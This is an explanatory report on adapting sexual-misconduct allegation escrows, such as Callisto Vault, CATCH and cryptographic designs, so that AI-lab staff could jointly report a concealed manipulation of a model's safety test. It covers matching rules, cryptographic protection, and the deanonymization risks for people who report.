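In 2019 Callisto decided to end its partnerships with colleges and offer its services directly to survivors. It introduced new tools for this in late 2020 and early 2021, and named them Callisto Vault in 2022. By the end of the 2021–22 academic year, they were open to more than half a million students on 38 campuses. On 16 October 2023 Callisto opened the Vault to anyone in the United States with a .edu e-mail address. *Looking Ahead* (DeTomasi, 2023) reported that accounts rose 32% within several weeks, with users joining from 91 new schools.

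### After a match

Callisto Vault sends nothing to a college or the police. Users can identify an assailant by about a dozen kinds of detail, such as a phone number, an e-mail address or a social media account, and Callisto encrypts their deposits. When two deposits match, a counselor first checks that they are genuine, because assailants sometimes enter their own details. The counselor contacts each survivor separately and explains the legal options. If both agree, the counselor can put them in touch, much as Psst does with users of its Safe.

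Callisto reports matches between survivors on different campuses, and even on opposite coasts, which the old college-based system would probably have missed. Some matches involved more than two survivors. These matches suggest that the wider pool works, but the overall match rate in the two-year pilot was 15%, the same as on campus in 2017–18.

Almost nothing is known about what survivors did after they were matched. Callisto has not published how many matched survivors agreed to talk to a counselor, how many made a formal complaint, or how many complaints led to a finding. Callisto's *Our Impact* gives survey results instead, such as the 75% of users who reported improved emotional well-being. DeTomasi told Tech Matters that the sensitivity of the data makes impact hard to show and that cases take years. Both points are fair, but a yearly total of formal complaints would reveal very little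 about any individual.

A match may be worth having even if no complaint follows. DeTomasi described a friend whom Jeffrey Epstein assaulted in 1991, and who believed for nearly 30 years that she was the only victim and that it was her fault. She began to recover when she saw in a newspaper how many others there were. For the engineer in the rerun test, a match would also be evidence about what had happened.

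In 2025, 598 of the military's 3,574 confidential reports, called Restricted Reports, became formal ones. That is 17%, about the same proportion as the year before. CATCH can have had only a small part in this. Even if each of the year's 48 matches had led two people to convert their reports, that would account for only 96 of the 598. The Department of Defense does not publish how many victims agreed to an investigation after a match.

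### The 2024 funding crisis

Callisto nearly closed less than a year after opening the Vault nationwide. On 25 September 2024 it announced that it had run out of money and needed $1 million to operate for one year. It stopped accepting new accounts. Existing users could still log in and download their written records, but Callisto (2024) warned that if it could find neither funds nor another organization to take over the technology, it would have to dissolve and delete the data.

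DeTomasi blamed several things. The founder had left during the pandemic, when students were away from campus, and Callisto was trying to reach survivors directly after years of marketing to universities. It is also hard to raise money for work on sexual assault, and donors who had paid to build a new technology were less interested in paying to run it.

Donations followed, including a large grant from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Just under two months after the announcement, Callisto said its board had voted unanimously to continue and that survivors could again create accounts and enter the matching system.

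No deposits were lost, but the crisis shows how much depositors rely on the escrow agent's survival. Someone who reports directly has at least delivered the report, whereas an unmatched deposit is useful only while the agent exists and accepts new deposits that might match it. For two months, new users could not make deposits that might have matched existing ones, and if Callisto had dissolved, every unmatched deposit would have been lost. An escrow for lab staff should therefore have several years of funding before it accepts its first deposit, and a named successor that has agreed to take over its records.

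### Workplace products

Some companies sell group reporting tools to employers. The best known is GoTogether, from the London company Vault Platform, which is unrelated to Callisto Vault. *Predicting Misconduct*, from SHRM, the American human resources association, describes GoTogether as a way of encouraging employees to report harassment or discrimination as part of a group. Vault Platform has since added software that looks for patterns in reports, including reports of fraud and safety violations.

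GoTogether's setting is closer to an AI lab than any college's is. There seem to be no public figures on how many employees have used it, how many found a match, or whether employers investigated more cases afterwards. The company has published a survey of misconduct at work. According to a summary by Corporate Compliance Insights, 84% of workers had witnessed or experienced more than one form of misconduct during their careers, and 48% of American respondents encountered misconduct at least once a month. If those numbers are right, workers have plenty to report, but the survey is not evidence that GoTogether gets them to report it.

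The customer is also the employer. This arrangement may work well when the accused is a junior manager whom the company would be glad to catch, but it is much less suitable for the rerun test, because the company itself benefits from the misleading score.

### What carries over to a lab

Several features of sexual assault make matching easier. The victim can often name one person, who may have a phone number or online account that a computer can compare exactly. If the assailant offends again, the new victim may also make a deposit, so a deposit with no match this year may have one next year. Each victim can also make a complete allegation alone, and a second allegation adds weight to the first but isn't needed to explain it.

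The rerun test shares little of this. None of the three employees knows who ordered the extra runs. The test happened once, so the pool of witnesses will not grow, and it may shrink as people leave. An escrow would therefore gain much less than CATCH does from six years of stored deposits. That would change only if the lab regularly reran tests. Staff on the next model might then notice the same thing, and an escrow could match deposits about different models, as Callisto matches reports of assaults in different years.

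The low deposit rates are a more serious warning. The table of witness pools is based on a 20% chance that each witness deposits. Callisto's match rates suggest a range with 3% in the middle, and Psst's first year gives no reason to expect a much higher rate. If the chance is 3% and the threshold is two, the chance of a release falls from 10% to about 0.3% with three witnesses, and from 93% to about 12% with twenty.

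A lab escrow has one clear advantage over Callisto, because its potential users are easy to find. Callisto has to reach survivors all over the country, many of whom do not know it exists. Everyone who might have seen the rerun test works for the same company, and at most a few hundred of them would have had access to the relevant systems. An outside organization could plausibly make sure all of them had heard of the escrow. It should ask them for personal e-mail addresses so that it could still reach them after they left the company. Knowing about the escrow would not make them trust it, but it would remove one of the most likely reasons for Callisto's low numbers.

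Lab staff would also need a substitute for the Facebook address. The Department of Defense's *About CATCH* lists the details that help investigators most, including the suspect's name, phone number, social media accounts and rank, and the date and location of the offense. The closest equivalents at a lab would be the model's name, the test and the date of the run. The engineer could supply all three. The operator might know only a job number and a few dates, and the editor only the model's name and a number that had disappeared from a draft.

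## Deciding whether two reports concern the same issue

Callisto's system works only when two people give it the same detail, which the engineer, the operator and the editor cannot all do. Callisto's users can because they are accusing a person. The system asks them only for one unique identifier for the assailant, the state where the incident happened and their own contact details.

*Callisto: A Cryptographic Approach to Detecting Serial Perpetrators of Sexual Misconduct* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which two deposits match if they share any one identifier, and a counselor can then add the identifiers missing from each. Suppose one survivor enters a phone number and an Instagram account, and another enters the same Instagram account and an e-mail address. Once the counselor has copied the missing details into both records, a deposit from a third survivor who knows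 only the phone number will match both.

Comparing identifiers takes no judgment, and the software can do it while they are encrypted. It misses a match if two survivors know different identifiers for the same person, but it rarely makes a false match, because few people share a phone number.

### Fixed fields

A lab escrow could ask each depositor for the model, the test, the date and the published commitment that the company may have broken. Arun and colleagues design their escrow around fields like these, many of them drop-down lists, and match two allegations only if every field is identical. They chose a strict rule because a false match can release an allegation too early, but strict rules also miss true matches. One suggested field is the type and intensity of the offense, with separate entries for fraud of at least $1,000 and fraud of more than $1 million. If two accountants reported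 the same fraud but estimated it at $900,000 and $1.1 million, their allegations would not match.

In the rerun test, the three depositors might fill in the form like this:

| Field | Engineer | Operator | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the new model | unknown | the new model |
| Test | bioweapons test | unknown | unknown |
| Date | five runs in March | several nights in March | date of an early draft |
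| Commitment | limit on test scores | unknown | accurate public reporting |

No two columns match in every field, so the strict rule produces no matches. Callisto's looser rule requires only one shared field, so it would match the engineer with the editor because both name the model. It would also match them with anyone else who had any concern about that model, and hundreds of people may be working on it.

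A lab's closest equivalent to a phone number is a machine-generated identifier, such as a job number or file name. The engineer's logs probably show the job number that the operator knows, so their deposits would match exactly if the form had a field for it. The editor's deposit still wouldn't match, because she has only a draft that neither of the others has seen. A leaked job number could also help identify the people who reported, because the company can check who looked it up.

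The date field should record when something happened, not when somebody reported it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which processes news in four-day windows. Articles about an incident can appear months or years later, so the monitor probably splits single incidents into several entries. The three lab employees also reported at different times, making their deposits in March, April and June.

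### A menu of categories

Instead of filling in details, a depositor could choose a type of concern from a menu, and the escrow could match people at the same company who made the same choice. This is quick and exposes little, but a short menu puts unrelated concerns together. Suppose ten unrelated deposits are spread evenly over 50 categories. The chance that all ten land in different categories is

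(50/50) × (49/50) × (48/50) × … × (41/50) ≈ 38%

so there is a 62% chance of at least one false match. With 5,000 categories, it is about 1%.

False matches also discourage people from depositing, because a depositor whose report is released with an unrelated one has in effect reported alone. The employee in the claimant's dilemma, who valued joint reporting at 10, reporting alone at −90 and the act of depositing at −1, needed a 10% chance of a match to make depositing worthwhile. If *f* is the chance of a false match, she needs the chance of a true match, *p*, to be greater than roughly (1 + 90*f*)/10.

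| Categories | Chance of any false match among ten deposits | Chance that a given deposit is in one | Chance of a true match she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 17% | impossible |
| 500 | 9% | 1.8% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 12% |

With 50 categories and a threshold of two, an employee should never deposit a report, however many colleagues share her concern. More deposits make a false match more likely, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of deposits. Even with 5,000 categories, forty unrelated deposits have a 14% chance of producing a false match.

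Real concerns are also unevenly spread. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorted AI incidents in the news into 25 types, and the six most common account for about 76% of the incidents. If each incident had one type, two incidents chosen at random would share a type about 11% of the time, compared with 4% if all types were equally common. Concerns at a lab may cluster even more, around the few tests that decide whether a model can be released.

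Finer categories reduce false matches but make the escrow miss more true ones. An escrow could get 5,000 categories by combining 50 types of concern with ten models and ten tests. If two witnesses to the same problem have an 80% chance of choosing the same type, and the same chance for the model and the test, they will agree on all three only 51% of the time. Suppose five people witness a problem, each has a 20% chance of depositing a report, and the escrow releases reports once two match. These disagreements then cut the chance of a release from 26% to about 16%.

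*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that people classify the same AI incidents differently, depending on their experience and understanding. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports that a software classifier sorting incidents into a list of security risks got 93% right in its best category and 13% in its worst.

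Newer models are more consistent. In *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently sorted AI incidents into 24 types of risk. The two models' agreement was between 0.88 and 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So an escrow might do better to let a model choose the category from the depositor's own account.

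But the two Claude models read the same records. The engineer and the editor would write different records, and even a perfectly consistent model might file the engineer's under testing and the editor's under public reporting.

### Comparing free text with a language model

A language model can also compare two accounts directly, so depositors can describe what they know in their own words instead of choosing a preset category.

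Zhang and colleagues tested how well a program could tell whether two news reports concerned the same AI incident. The program found 82% of the true pairs, but only 51% of the pairs it matched were correct. Its overall accuracy was still 96%, because nearly all the pairs it examined were unrelated and it wrongly matched only about 3% of those. There were so many unrelated pairs, however, that these errors made up about half of its matches.

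The same thing would happen in an escrow. Ten deposits form 45 pairs. If just one pair concerns the same issue, a program with these error rates would find 0.8 true matches and 1.4 false ones on average, so only 37% of its matches would be correct.

A lab escrow could do better or worse than that. The unrelated reports in the test were chosen for being similar, and a small program compared numerical summaries of the texts. A current language model reading both accounts in full would probably make fewer mistakes. But news reports of one event tend to repeat the same names and facts, which makes them easier to match. Zhang and colleagues also left out reports that did not identify an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. A report of the editor's missing number might well have lacked one of these.

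Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to group records from three incident databases. Their software first shortlisted records that were dated within 45 days of each other and shared enough words. The model then sorted the shortlisted records into incidents, with instructions to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". For certain pairs that the model judged to be the same incident, two more runs judged the pair again without seeing the first verdict, and the majority verdict was used.

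Repeating the comparison takes little extra work and would suit an escrow. The shortlist would work poorly there, because two reports of the same issue may share hardly any words if one describes log entries and the other describes a draft report. A lab escrow doesn't need a shortlist, since even 100 deposits form only 4,950 pairs.

The instructions would also have to change, asking the model to judge whether one event could have produced both observations, even if the accounts look nothing alike. For example, someone who reran a failed test until it passed would leave extra runs in the logs and a higher score in an early draft. This approach has the best chance of matching complementary signals, but it risks false matches, because an imaginative reader can connect almost any two oddities at the same company. An unusually large computing bill would also fit the story of the repeated test.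 Taking the majority answer from three runs of the model helps with random errors, but not if the model makes the same false match every time.

With more than two deposits, the escrow also needs a rule for chains, in which two reports match a third but not each other. In an early experiment, Zhang and colleagues' program grouped two reports whenever both matched a third, which produced a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports. They then required each new report to match every report already in its cluster. This was much safer, though in a test it produced 476 clusters for 351 real incidents.

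The stricter rule could prevent a release in the rerun test case. The engineer's account may match the operator's because both describe repeated runs, and it may match the editor's because both concern the model's test results. But the operator's recurring job and the editor's missing number have no obvious connection without the engineer's account, so at a threshold of three the escrow would release nothing. A reasonable compromise is to require every deposit to match the same central one. The problem doesn't arise at a threshold of two, which is another reason to prefer it.

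Free text exposes more than a menu does, because whoever runs the model can read the deposits. An escrow for Anthropic's staff could hardly send deposits to Claude on Anthropic's servers, so it would need to run an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines.

### A human screener

The military's CATCH program relies on people to match reports. Users enter whatever they remember about a suspect and can add a photograph. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from NCIS, the Navy's criminal investigation service, the database "is not automated", and agents at headquarters assess every entry, which takes time. A person can spot a match from a half-remembered name or a blurry picture that an exact comparison would miss.

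The Department of Defense protects victims' identities by keeping their names out of the entries and showing the entries only to designated investigators at headquarters, away from the victim's own base. Some victims still identify themselves by accident, for instance by writing that the suspect is their supervisor and naming him. The program then deletes the entry, and the victim can submit a new one. A lab escrow could not be this strict, because almost any useful deposit hints at its author. For example, if a deposit describes five runs in an evaluation log, only a few people could have noticed them.

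A lab screener would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a job schedule and a set of test runs as evidence of the same issue. Most people with that knowledge work at an AI company or used to. A former evaluations researcher with no shares in any of the labs would be a good choice. A language model could propose matches for the researcher to accept or reject.

The screener would also need a written definition of "the same issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), from the organization behind the AI Incident Database, treats one incident as a variant of another if they share the same causes, produce similar harms and involve the same AI systems. Under that definition, rerunning a test on this year's model and rerunning it on next year's would be separate issues. An escrow meant to catch repeated misconduct should drop the requirement that the systems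 be the same.

Even a good definition will leave doubtful cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable, even though the database's editors can look for further news reports. A screener who holds two confidential deposits can't ask other people for more information about them.

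### Groups and unequal claims

The second threshold Ayres and Unkovic considered would match complaints by group, counting those about the same department together. They think this may be necessary to establish a pattern of conduct, but ask whether a large history department should have the same threshold as a tiny classics department.

A threshold that suits a small group can be far too low for a large one. Suppose a lab's staff make one deposit a year for every 50 employees, all on unrelated matters. With a threshold of two, a group of 100 people has a 59% chance of a coincidental release within a year, while a team of ten has about a 2% chance. Group matching would not help much with the rerun test either, because the three witnesses work on different teams, and the smallest group that includes them all may be everyone working on the model.

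Ayres and Unkovic think the hardest part of matching may be deciding whether two allegations are similar enough. In their example, one student reports that a professor demanded sexual favors and threatened her grades, and another reports that he makes inappropriate jokes in lectures. Both complaints are legitimate. But if the escrow forwards them together, the first student is the only one making the more serious accusation, which is what she used the escrow to avoid. If it doesn't match them, both complaints may stay unmatched, and the professor may go on harassing students.

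They offer no formula, but say the screener should consider what the person with the graver complaint would probably want, decide whether to err toward too many matches or too few, and accept that some decisions will be regrettable. Forwarding every match made in good faith would be simpler, but they warn that the harm to some users might deter others from using the escrow.

The same thing can happen at a lab even when every field matches. Suppose the engineer writes that somebody is hiding a failed bioweapons test, and a colleague complains that the results of that test were filed a week late. Both reports list the same model, test and date. After the reports are released, the engineer alone is accusing the company of concealment, and her colleague can truthfully say he was only complaining about paperwork.

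Keeping grave and minor deposits apart would be a mistake, though, because a minor observation may supply evidence that a grave one lacks. The editor, for example, might think she is reporting a typing error. Two deposits can belong together as evidence even if the depositors are not willing to make the same accusation. When someone deposits, the escrow could ask whether she would accept release alongside a person who saw the same thing but does not allege wrongdoing. The screener would then not have to guess, and because every depositor gets the question, it would reveal nothing about other deposits.

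### Asking depositors to confirm a match

Depositors are best able to spot a false match. Suppose they reject 90% of the false matches that an escrow proposes and accept 95% of the true ones. In the earlier example, where only 37% of proposed matches were correct, about 85% of the matches they accepted would be correct.

After a match, users of CATCH and Callisto Vault mainly have to decide whether to go ahead. A CATCH user who declines can stay in the system in case of another match. A lab depositor would first have to judge whether the two deposits really concern the same issue, so she would need to know something about the other one.

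Asking the engineer whether the reports match reveals that somebody else has probably reported a similar concern, which is what someone probing the escrow wants to find out. Describing the other report reveals more. If the escrow mentions a job that kept running at night, the engineer can guess that the report came from one of a few operators. She may also start to remember the runs as happening at night, so her account would no longer be independent of the operator's. The escrow should therefore lock each original account before asking any questions, and send the recipient the locked version.

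It could avoid much of this by asking every depositor for more detail soon after the deposit, whether or not there is a possible match. The engineer would receive only a request for the job number and the times of the runs, with no mention of another report. This would take more of the screener's time, and some depositors would stop answering.

Ayres and Unkovic's preference for automatic release makes sense when two people have entered the same phone number. It also makes sense at a lab when two deposits match exactly on something equally specific and both depositors have agreed to automatic release. The engineer's and the operator's deposits could be released together because they share a job number. Somebody would have to ask the editor which draft she saw and what the number was before adding her deposit.

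## Keeping deposits secret until the threshold is met

The simplest escrow agent is one trusted person or office, such as a lawyer or a company's ombuds office, which hears complaints outside the management chain. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) compares this to sorting sealed envelopes. Each accuser writes the name of the accused on the outside and her own name on the inside. The agent puts envelopes with the same name on the outside in one pile and opens a pile only when it is big enough.

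Only the agent's honesty keeps the envelopes shut. In May, the agent in the rerun test would hold two deposits, one from the engineer and one from the operator, each with a name attached. If the company pressured the agent, or a clerk leaked the file, the company would learn who suspects it, what they saw, and that there are still too few of them for a release. A subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) could expose the same information even if everyone acted honestly. Technical staff are also a risk, since the administrators of a computer system can usually read nearly everything on it.

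Arun and colleagues add that any single agent will put some people off. Employees may doubt that an ombuds office would stand up to a senior executive, or that a commercial agent is independent of whoever funds it. If the engineer trusts the agent but the operator does not, there will be no match.

### How Callisto locks a deposit

Callisto's 2018 design encrypts each deposit in the user's browser. Nobody can open a deposit until a second one names the same person, and then a lawyer can open both. The method works for any exact identifier, so suppose the engineer and the operator use it with the job number in place of an assailant's phone number.

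The engineer's browser first turns the job number into a fixed code. Callisto's formula for doing this needs a secret key, which is kept on a separate key server. If the formula needed no secret key, anyone with a copy of the database could run every possible job number or phone number through it and look for matching codes, because these numbers are short.

The key server has to apply its key without receiving the job number. In the standard method, the browser converts the job number into a number *x*, raises it to a random power *r*, and sends the server only the result, *x*ʳ. The server raises that to the power *s*, its secret key, and returns it. The browser then undoes *r*, which leaves *x*ˢ because (*x*ʳ)ˢ = (*x*ˢ)ʳ. The operator's browser will pick a different *r* but get the same *x*ˢ, and so the same code.

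The browser derives a tag, a slope *a* and a key *k* from the code. The slope and key define the line *Y* = *aX* + *k*. The browser also converts the engineer's account ID into a number *U* and calculates *Y* at *X* = *U*. The resulting point is her share of the secret.

The browser then encrypts her written account with a fresh key, locks that key with *k*, and encrypts the locked key and her point so that only Callisto's lawyer can read them. It sends the encrypted data and the tag to the database, but the slope and *k* never leave her computer.

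When the operator deposits, his tag is the same as hers, so the database reports a match. The lawyer decrypts the two points, draws the line through them, finds *k* and opens both accounts.

Callisto's sums wrap around at a 78-digit prime number. This example uses 101 instead, so 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. Suppose the job number gives a slope of 17 and a key of 42.

- The engineer's *U* is 5. Her height is 17 × 5 + 42 = 127, which wraps to 26.
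- The operator's *U* is 8. His height is 17 × 8 + 42 = 178, which wraps to 77.
- From (5, 26) and (8, 77), the lawyer finds the slope, (77 − 26) ÷ (8 − 5) = 17.
- The key is then 26 − 17 × 5 = −59, which wraps to 42.

With only the engineer's point, the lawyer could not rule out any key from 0 to 100. A key of 0, for example, would fit a slope of 86, because 86 × 5 is 430, which also wraps to 26. Every other key fits some slope too.

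If the engineer deposits twice about the same job, she produces the same point again, so she can't unlock anything by herself. A threshold of three would need a curve, *Y* = *aX*² + *bX* + *k*, which takes three points to determine. Rajan and colleagues say their design extends to any threshold, but they kept it at two, partly because it seemed unreasonable to ask distressed users to choose one.

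The key server is the weak point, because anyone who stole its key and the database could test guesses until the tags matched. A lab that did this could quickly find out which jobs people had reported, since it has a complete list of its own job numbers. To make theft harder, Callisto splits the key between two servers with different administrators. It also limits how fast anyone can send requests.

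Kuykendall and colleagues describe three further attacks, two of which Arun and colleagues also point out. Users have to log in to the key server, so whoever controls it can see who is depositing and when. A user with access to the database can request the code for any identifier and count the deposits about it. Because the design doesn't tie a deposit to its author's verified identity, a malicious user can deposit under a made-up name or somebody else's.

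### Dividing the agent among several parties

Arun and colleagues' own design, the Secure Allegation Escrow, replaces the single agent with several independent organizations. For a lab, these might be a whistleblower charity, a law firm, a university, a professional association and a nonprofit in another country.

Employees register in advance. To register, the engineer proves her identity, for instance with a certificate from her employer. Her device creates a batch of one-time keys, perhaps ten for the year, and sends each organization only a share of each key. The organizations jointly stamp every key as belonging to a registered user, and only she receives the complete stamp. The organizations also compute a code from each key and record it with her name.

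To make a deposit, she connects through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and presents one of her keys with its stamp. Each organization can check the stamp, but none has seen the whole key before, so none can tell whose it is. She encrypts her account and gives each organization a share of the decryption key and a share of a scrambled version of the fields to be matched.

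To match deposits, the organizations then jointly compute a code for each one, with every organization working only on its own shares. Two deposits with the same code match, though no organization has seen what either one is about. Once the matching deposits meet the thresholds their depositors chose, the organizations pool their shares and decrypt the accounts. They also recompute the codes they filed at registration, which gives them the depositors' names.

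With five organizations, nobody would be exposed if two turned malicious, but any three could open every deposit whenever they liked. If each organization independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that a majority is compromised is about 0.9% with five organizations and 0.09% with nine, compared with 10% for a single agent. The real gain would be smaller, because one software bug or one court could affect several organizations at once. Arun and colleagues suggest running different versions of the software on different machines and stopping the system if their results disagree.

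A security proof shows that an attacker who controls a minority of the organizations, and any number of users, learns no more than an ideal trusted agent would reveal under the same rules. Those rules do let the organizations see each deposit's threshold and, where thresholds are above two, sometimes see that deposits match before releasing them. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on every organization continuing to cooperate. If one drops out, the others can rebuild its share, but the system can then withstand fewer corrupt organizations.

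Arun and colleagues tested a prototype on up to nine cloud servers in places as far apart as Virginia, Sydney and Mumbai. Registering a key took tens of seconds, mostly because of delays between the servers, and 60 people registering at once hardly slowed it down. Having a million allegations already in the database made a negligible difference. They measured how many allegations could be filed per minute, while a lab escrow might receive a few per month.

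Rajan and colleagues object that people find it hard to trust a collective, because it is unclear who is accountable if something goes wrong. They also object that advance registration shows the registering authority who is likely to use the escrow. The second objection no longer holds if every employee registers on joining the company, as Arun and colleagues propose. The first is harder to answer, because an engineer can check the record of one charity much more easily than she can assess five organizations and a cryptographic protocol.

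### Other ways to protect deposits

WhoToo, proposed by Kuykendall and colleagues, also divides the agent among several servers. Depositors use group signatures, so anyone can confirm that a registered user signed, but only enough servers acting together can identify that user. The servers store a list of everyone accused as the roots of an encrypted polynomial. If two deposits concern issue 3 and one concerns issue 7, the polynomial is (*x* − 3)²(*x* − 7). Its slope is zero at 3 but not at 7, which reveals that issue 3 has two deposits. The real test adds randomness to prevent false alarms, and the servers run it without decrypting the list. Before a match, they see only the total number of deposits.

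WhoToo uses one threshold for everybody, and each new deposit takes more work to process than the last. Kuykendall and colleagues did not measure its speed. Arun and colleagues consider the growing workload a serious flaw because an attacker could clog the system with junk deposits. This matters less at a lab, where the escrow may hold a few dozen deposits and can limit how many each employee makes, so WhoToo's tighter secrecy may be worth the extra computing. However, WhoToo left one step unspecified, and Hevia and Mergudich-Thal (2021), in *Implementing Secure Reporting of Sexual Misconduct*, found that the obvious way to program it would have compromised anonymity. Their version, WhoToo+, fixes this and matches each deposit in a constant number of joint operations, however many the escrow already holds.

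*It Takes Two to #MeToo* (Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia, 2018) relies on secure hardware instead. Its system, EConfidante, keeps the decryption key only inside enclaves, protected areas of an Intel processor that even the machine's administrators cannot read. Outsiders can verify which program an enclave is running before they send it a deposit. Unmatched deposits should therefore stay secret even if every administrator is corrupt. However, researchers had already shown many ways to extract secrets from these enclaves by watching their side effects, and if one succeeds, depositors must again trust the administrators. Rajan and colleagues also object that no human judges what to do with a match and that users can't delete deposits from the system's permanent ledger.

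*SeCritMass* (Breuer 2024) proposes a petition whose text is public but whose signatures stay encrypted until there are enough of them. Each new signature comes with one fragment of the decryption key, so the last signature needed completes the key and unlocks them all. The people who check signers' identities don't know which petition they are signing. Everybody signs the same statement, which avoids the problem of matching, but somebody has to write that statement, and none of the three witnesses to the rerun test knows enough to write it. An ombuds office could instead open a standing petition for each of the lab's published safety commitments. It would have to keep the list of encrypted signatures private, because otherwise the company could watch the count rise.

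All of these methods except secure hardware need exact matches, so the others could not add the editor's deposit to the other two. An enclave could run a language model that compares the accounts without letting any administrator see the text. Such a model needs far more than the 128 megabytes of protected memory that Harnik and colleagues had, but some current AI chips offer a similar protected mode for large models. Until somebody tests such a system, a lab escrow could lock every deposit by its exact identifiers and let depositors decide whether a screener may also read the text.

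### What a court could demand

Callisto's encryption also defends against subpoenas. Rajan and colleagues explain that if Callisto received a subpoena for encrypted records and one of its employees had the key, it would have to make the employee decrypt them. So no employee holds a key to the identifying details or accounts, even after a match. Outside lawyers hold the keys and can use them only on deposits that have matched.

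Callisto requires anyone with a decryption key to be an attorney who receives the deposit as a request for legal advice. It intends whatever the attorney decrypts to be covered by attorney-client privilege, which generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court. Depositors rely mainly on encryption until there is a match, and then they rely on privilege.

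Neither Callisto nor the Secure Allegation Escrow protects deposits completely. A court might order the operators of Callisto's two key servers to help test a list of job numbers against the database. With the Secure Allegation Escrow, it would need to compel a majority of the participating organizations, which is harder if they are in different countries. Callisto also tries to prevent itself from looking up a named user's activity by storing a scrambled combination of her e-mail address and a four-digit PIN, but someone who had the address and the stored records could try all 10,000 PINs.

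Privilege protects what the engineer tells her lawyer, but not the underlying facts, so she might still have to testify about what she saw in the logs. It may not apply if she gives the lawyer a statement only to pass on to a regulator. Privilege is therefore more likely to apply under Callisto's practice of offering advice after a match than under automatic release. A former evaluations researcher who screens the deposits should work under the lawyer's direction, because American courts have sometimes extended privilege to experts who help a lawyer advise a client.

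### Timing and network traffic

Encryption hides a deposit's contents, but not the fact that somebody made one. Suppose an informant at one of the escrow's servers tells the company when deposits arrive. If the escrow receives five deposits a year, the chance of one arriving on any given day is about 1.4%, so a deposit on the day the engineer opened the logs would point strongly to her.

As a remedy, Arun and colleagues propose that the escrow's operators and other well-wishers send dummy deposits at random times. These look the same as real deposits while encrypted, and they never match anything because they concern random strings of characters. If an average of three dummies arrive per day, there is a 95% chance that at least one arrives on the day in question, whether or not the engineer deposits. Dummies work less well if a screener reads the deposits, because they would have to be believable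 stories, which might produce false matches.

Registration can give people away too. An employee who signs up the day after an argument about a safety test has all but revealed that she plans to make a deposit. This is the main reason to enroll everybody when they join the lab. If the lab won't cooperate, an outside organization can invite the whole staff, but then the list of those who accepted is also sensitive.

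Dummy deposits sent by the escrow do not disguise traffic from the engineer's laptop. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator who can use tools that collect security logs from across the company, track sensitive data leaving it and flag unusual behavior by individuals. The article cites figures from the data firm Revelio Labs showing 33 openings for insider-threat work at Anthropic this year, up from 14 last year, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. The labs have a legitimate reason for this work, since Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that foreign states are trying to steal from them. But the same tools could also record a visit to the escrow's website, and a connection to Tor from a company laptop would look even more unusual.

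Depositors should therefore use their own phones, away from the company's network. Even downloading the escrow's app could be a clue, so Arun and colleagues suggest bundling it with common software, or having a fraction of all visitors to a popular web page download it. A lab escrow could also have every enrolled employee's phone send an encrypted message of the same size once a week, empty unless the employee has written a deposit. EConfidante similarly sends the authorities a message of constant length at regular intervals, even when there are no matches. Sending weekly can delay a deposit by up to a week, which is tolerable unless the model is about to be released.

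### What the text gives away

A deposit's wording could identify its author if the text leaks, or if the recipient shows it to the lab with the name removed. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model agent that uses measurements of writing style to identify who wrote a news article. The paper also uses the agent's reasoning to guide rewrites that keep the meaning but make the writer harder to identify. An escrow could offer such a rewrite on the depositor's own device, alongside the locked original.

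Rewriting does not disguise what a person knows about. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked it to pick the author from five experts in the field. It was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Chance is a fairer baseline here than the human researchers' score, which was oddly low at 11%. The model had no citations to use and relied mostly on the choice of problem and the way the authors framed it.

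Specific details are more dangerous to anonymity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some personal information. An AI agent with web search correctly identified nine of the 33 who talked about their past research and named the wrong person for two, as far as the researchers could verify. Searches on other profiles cost between $1 and $4 per person.

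A lab could do better than that, because it has its own records. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team feeds news stories based on leaks into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack and e-mail, which then suggests which files contained the information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether this has caught anyone, but the method would work well on the engineer's account of five runs in an evaluation log. A few broad clues can also identify someone when combined. If 300 people work on the model and a deposit contains three unrelated clues, each fitting one employee in six, only one or two people will fit all three.

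Leaving out the details would protect the engineer but make her deposit harder to match and less useful as evidence. It is better for the recipient to keep its requests to the lab broad. If it asks for the logs of every bioweapons test that year instead of the logs of one job in March, the request doesn't point to the few people who knew about that job.

Even the decision to investigate can expose a whistleblower. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor who receives confidential reports and then audits a company where only a few employees had the relevant information. They propose choosing companies partly at random, so that an audit doesn't prove that anyone reported. A number δ sets the strength of the protection. If δ is 0.1, watching the audits can add at most five percentage points to the company's chance of correctly guessing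 whether a particular report exists.

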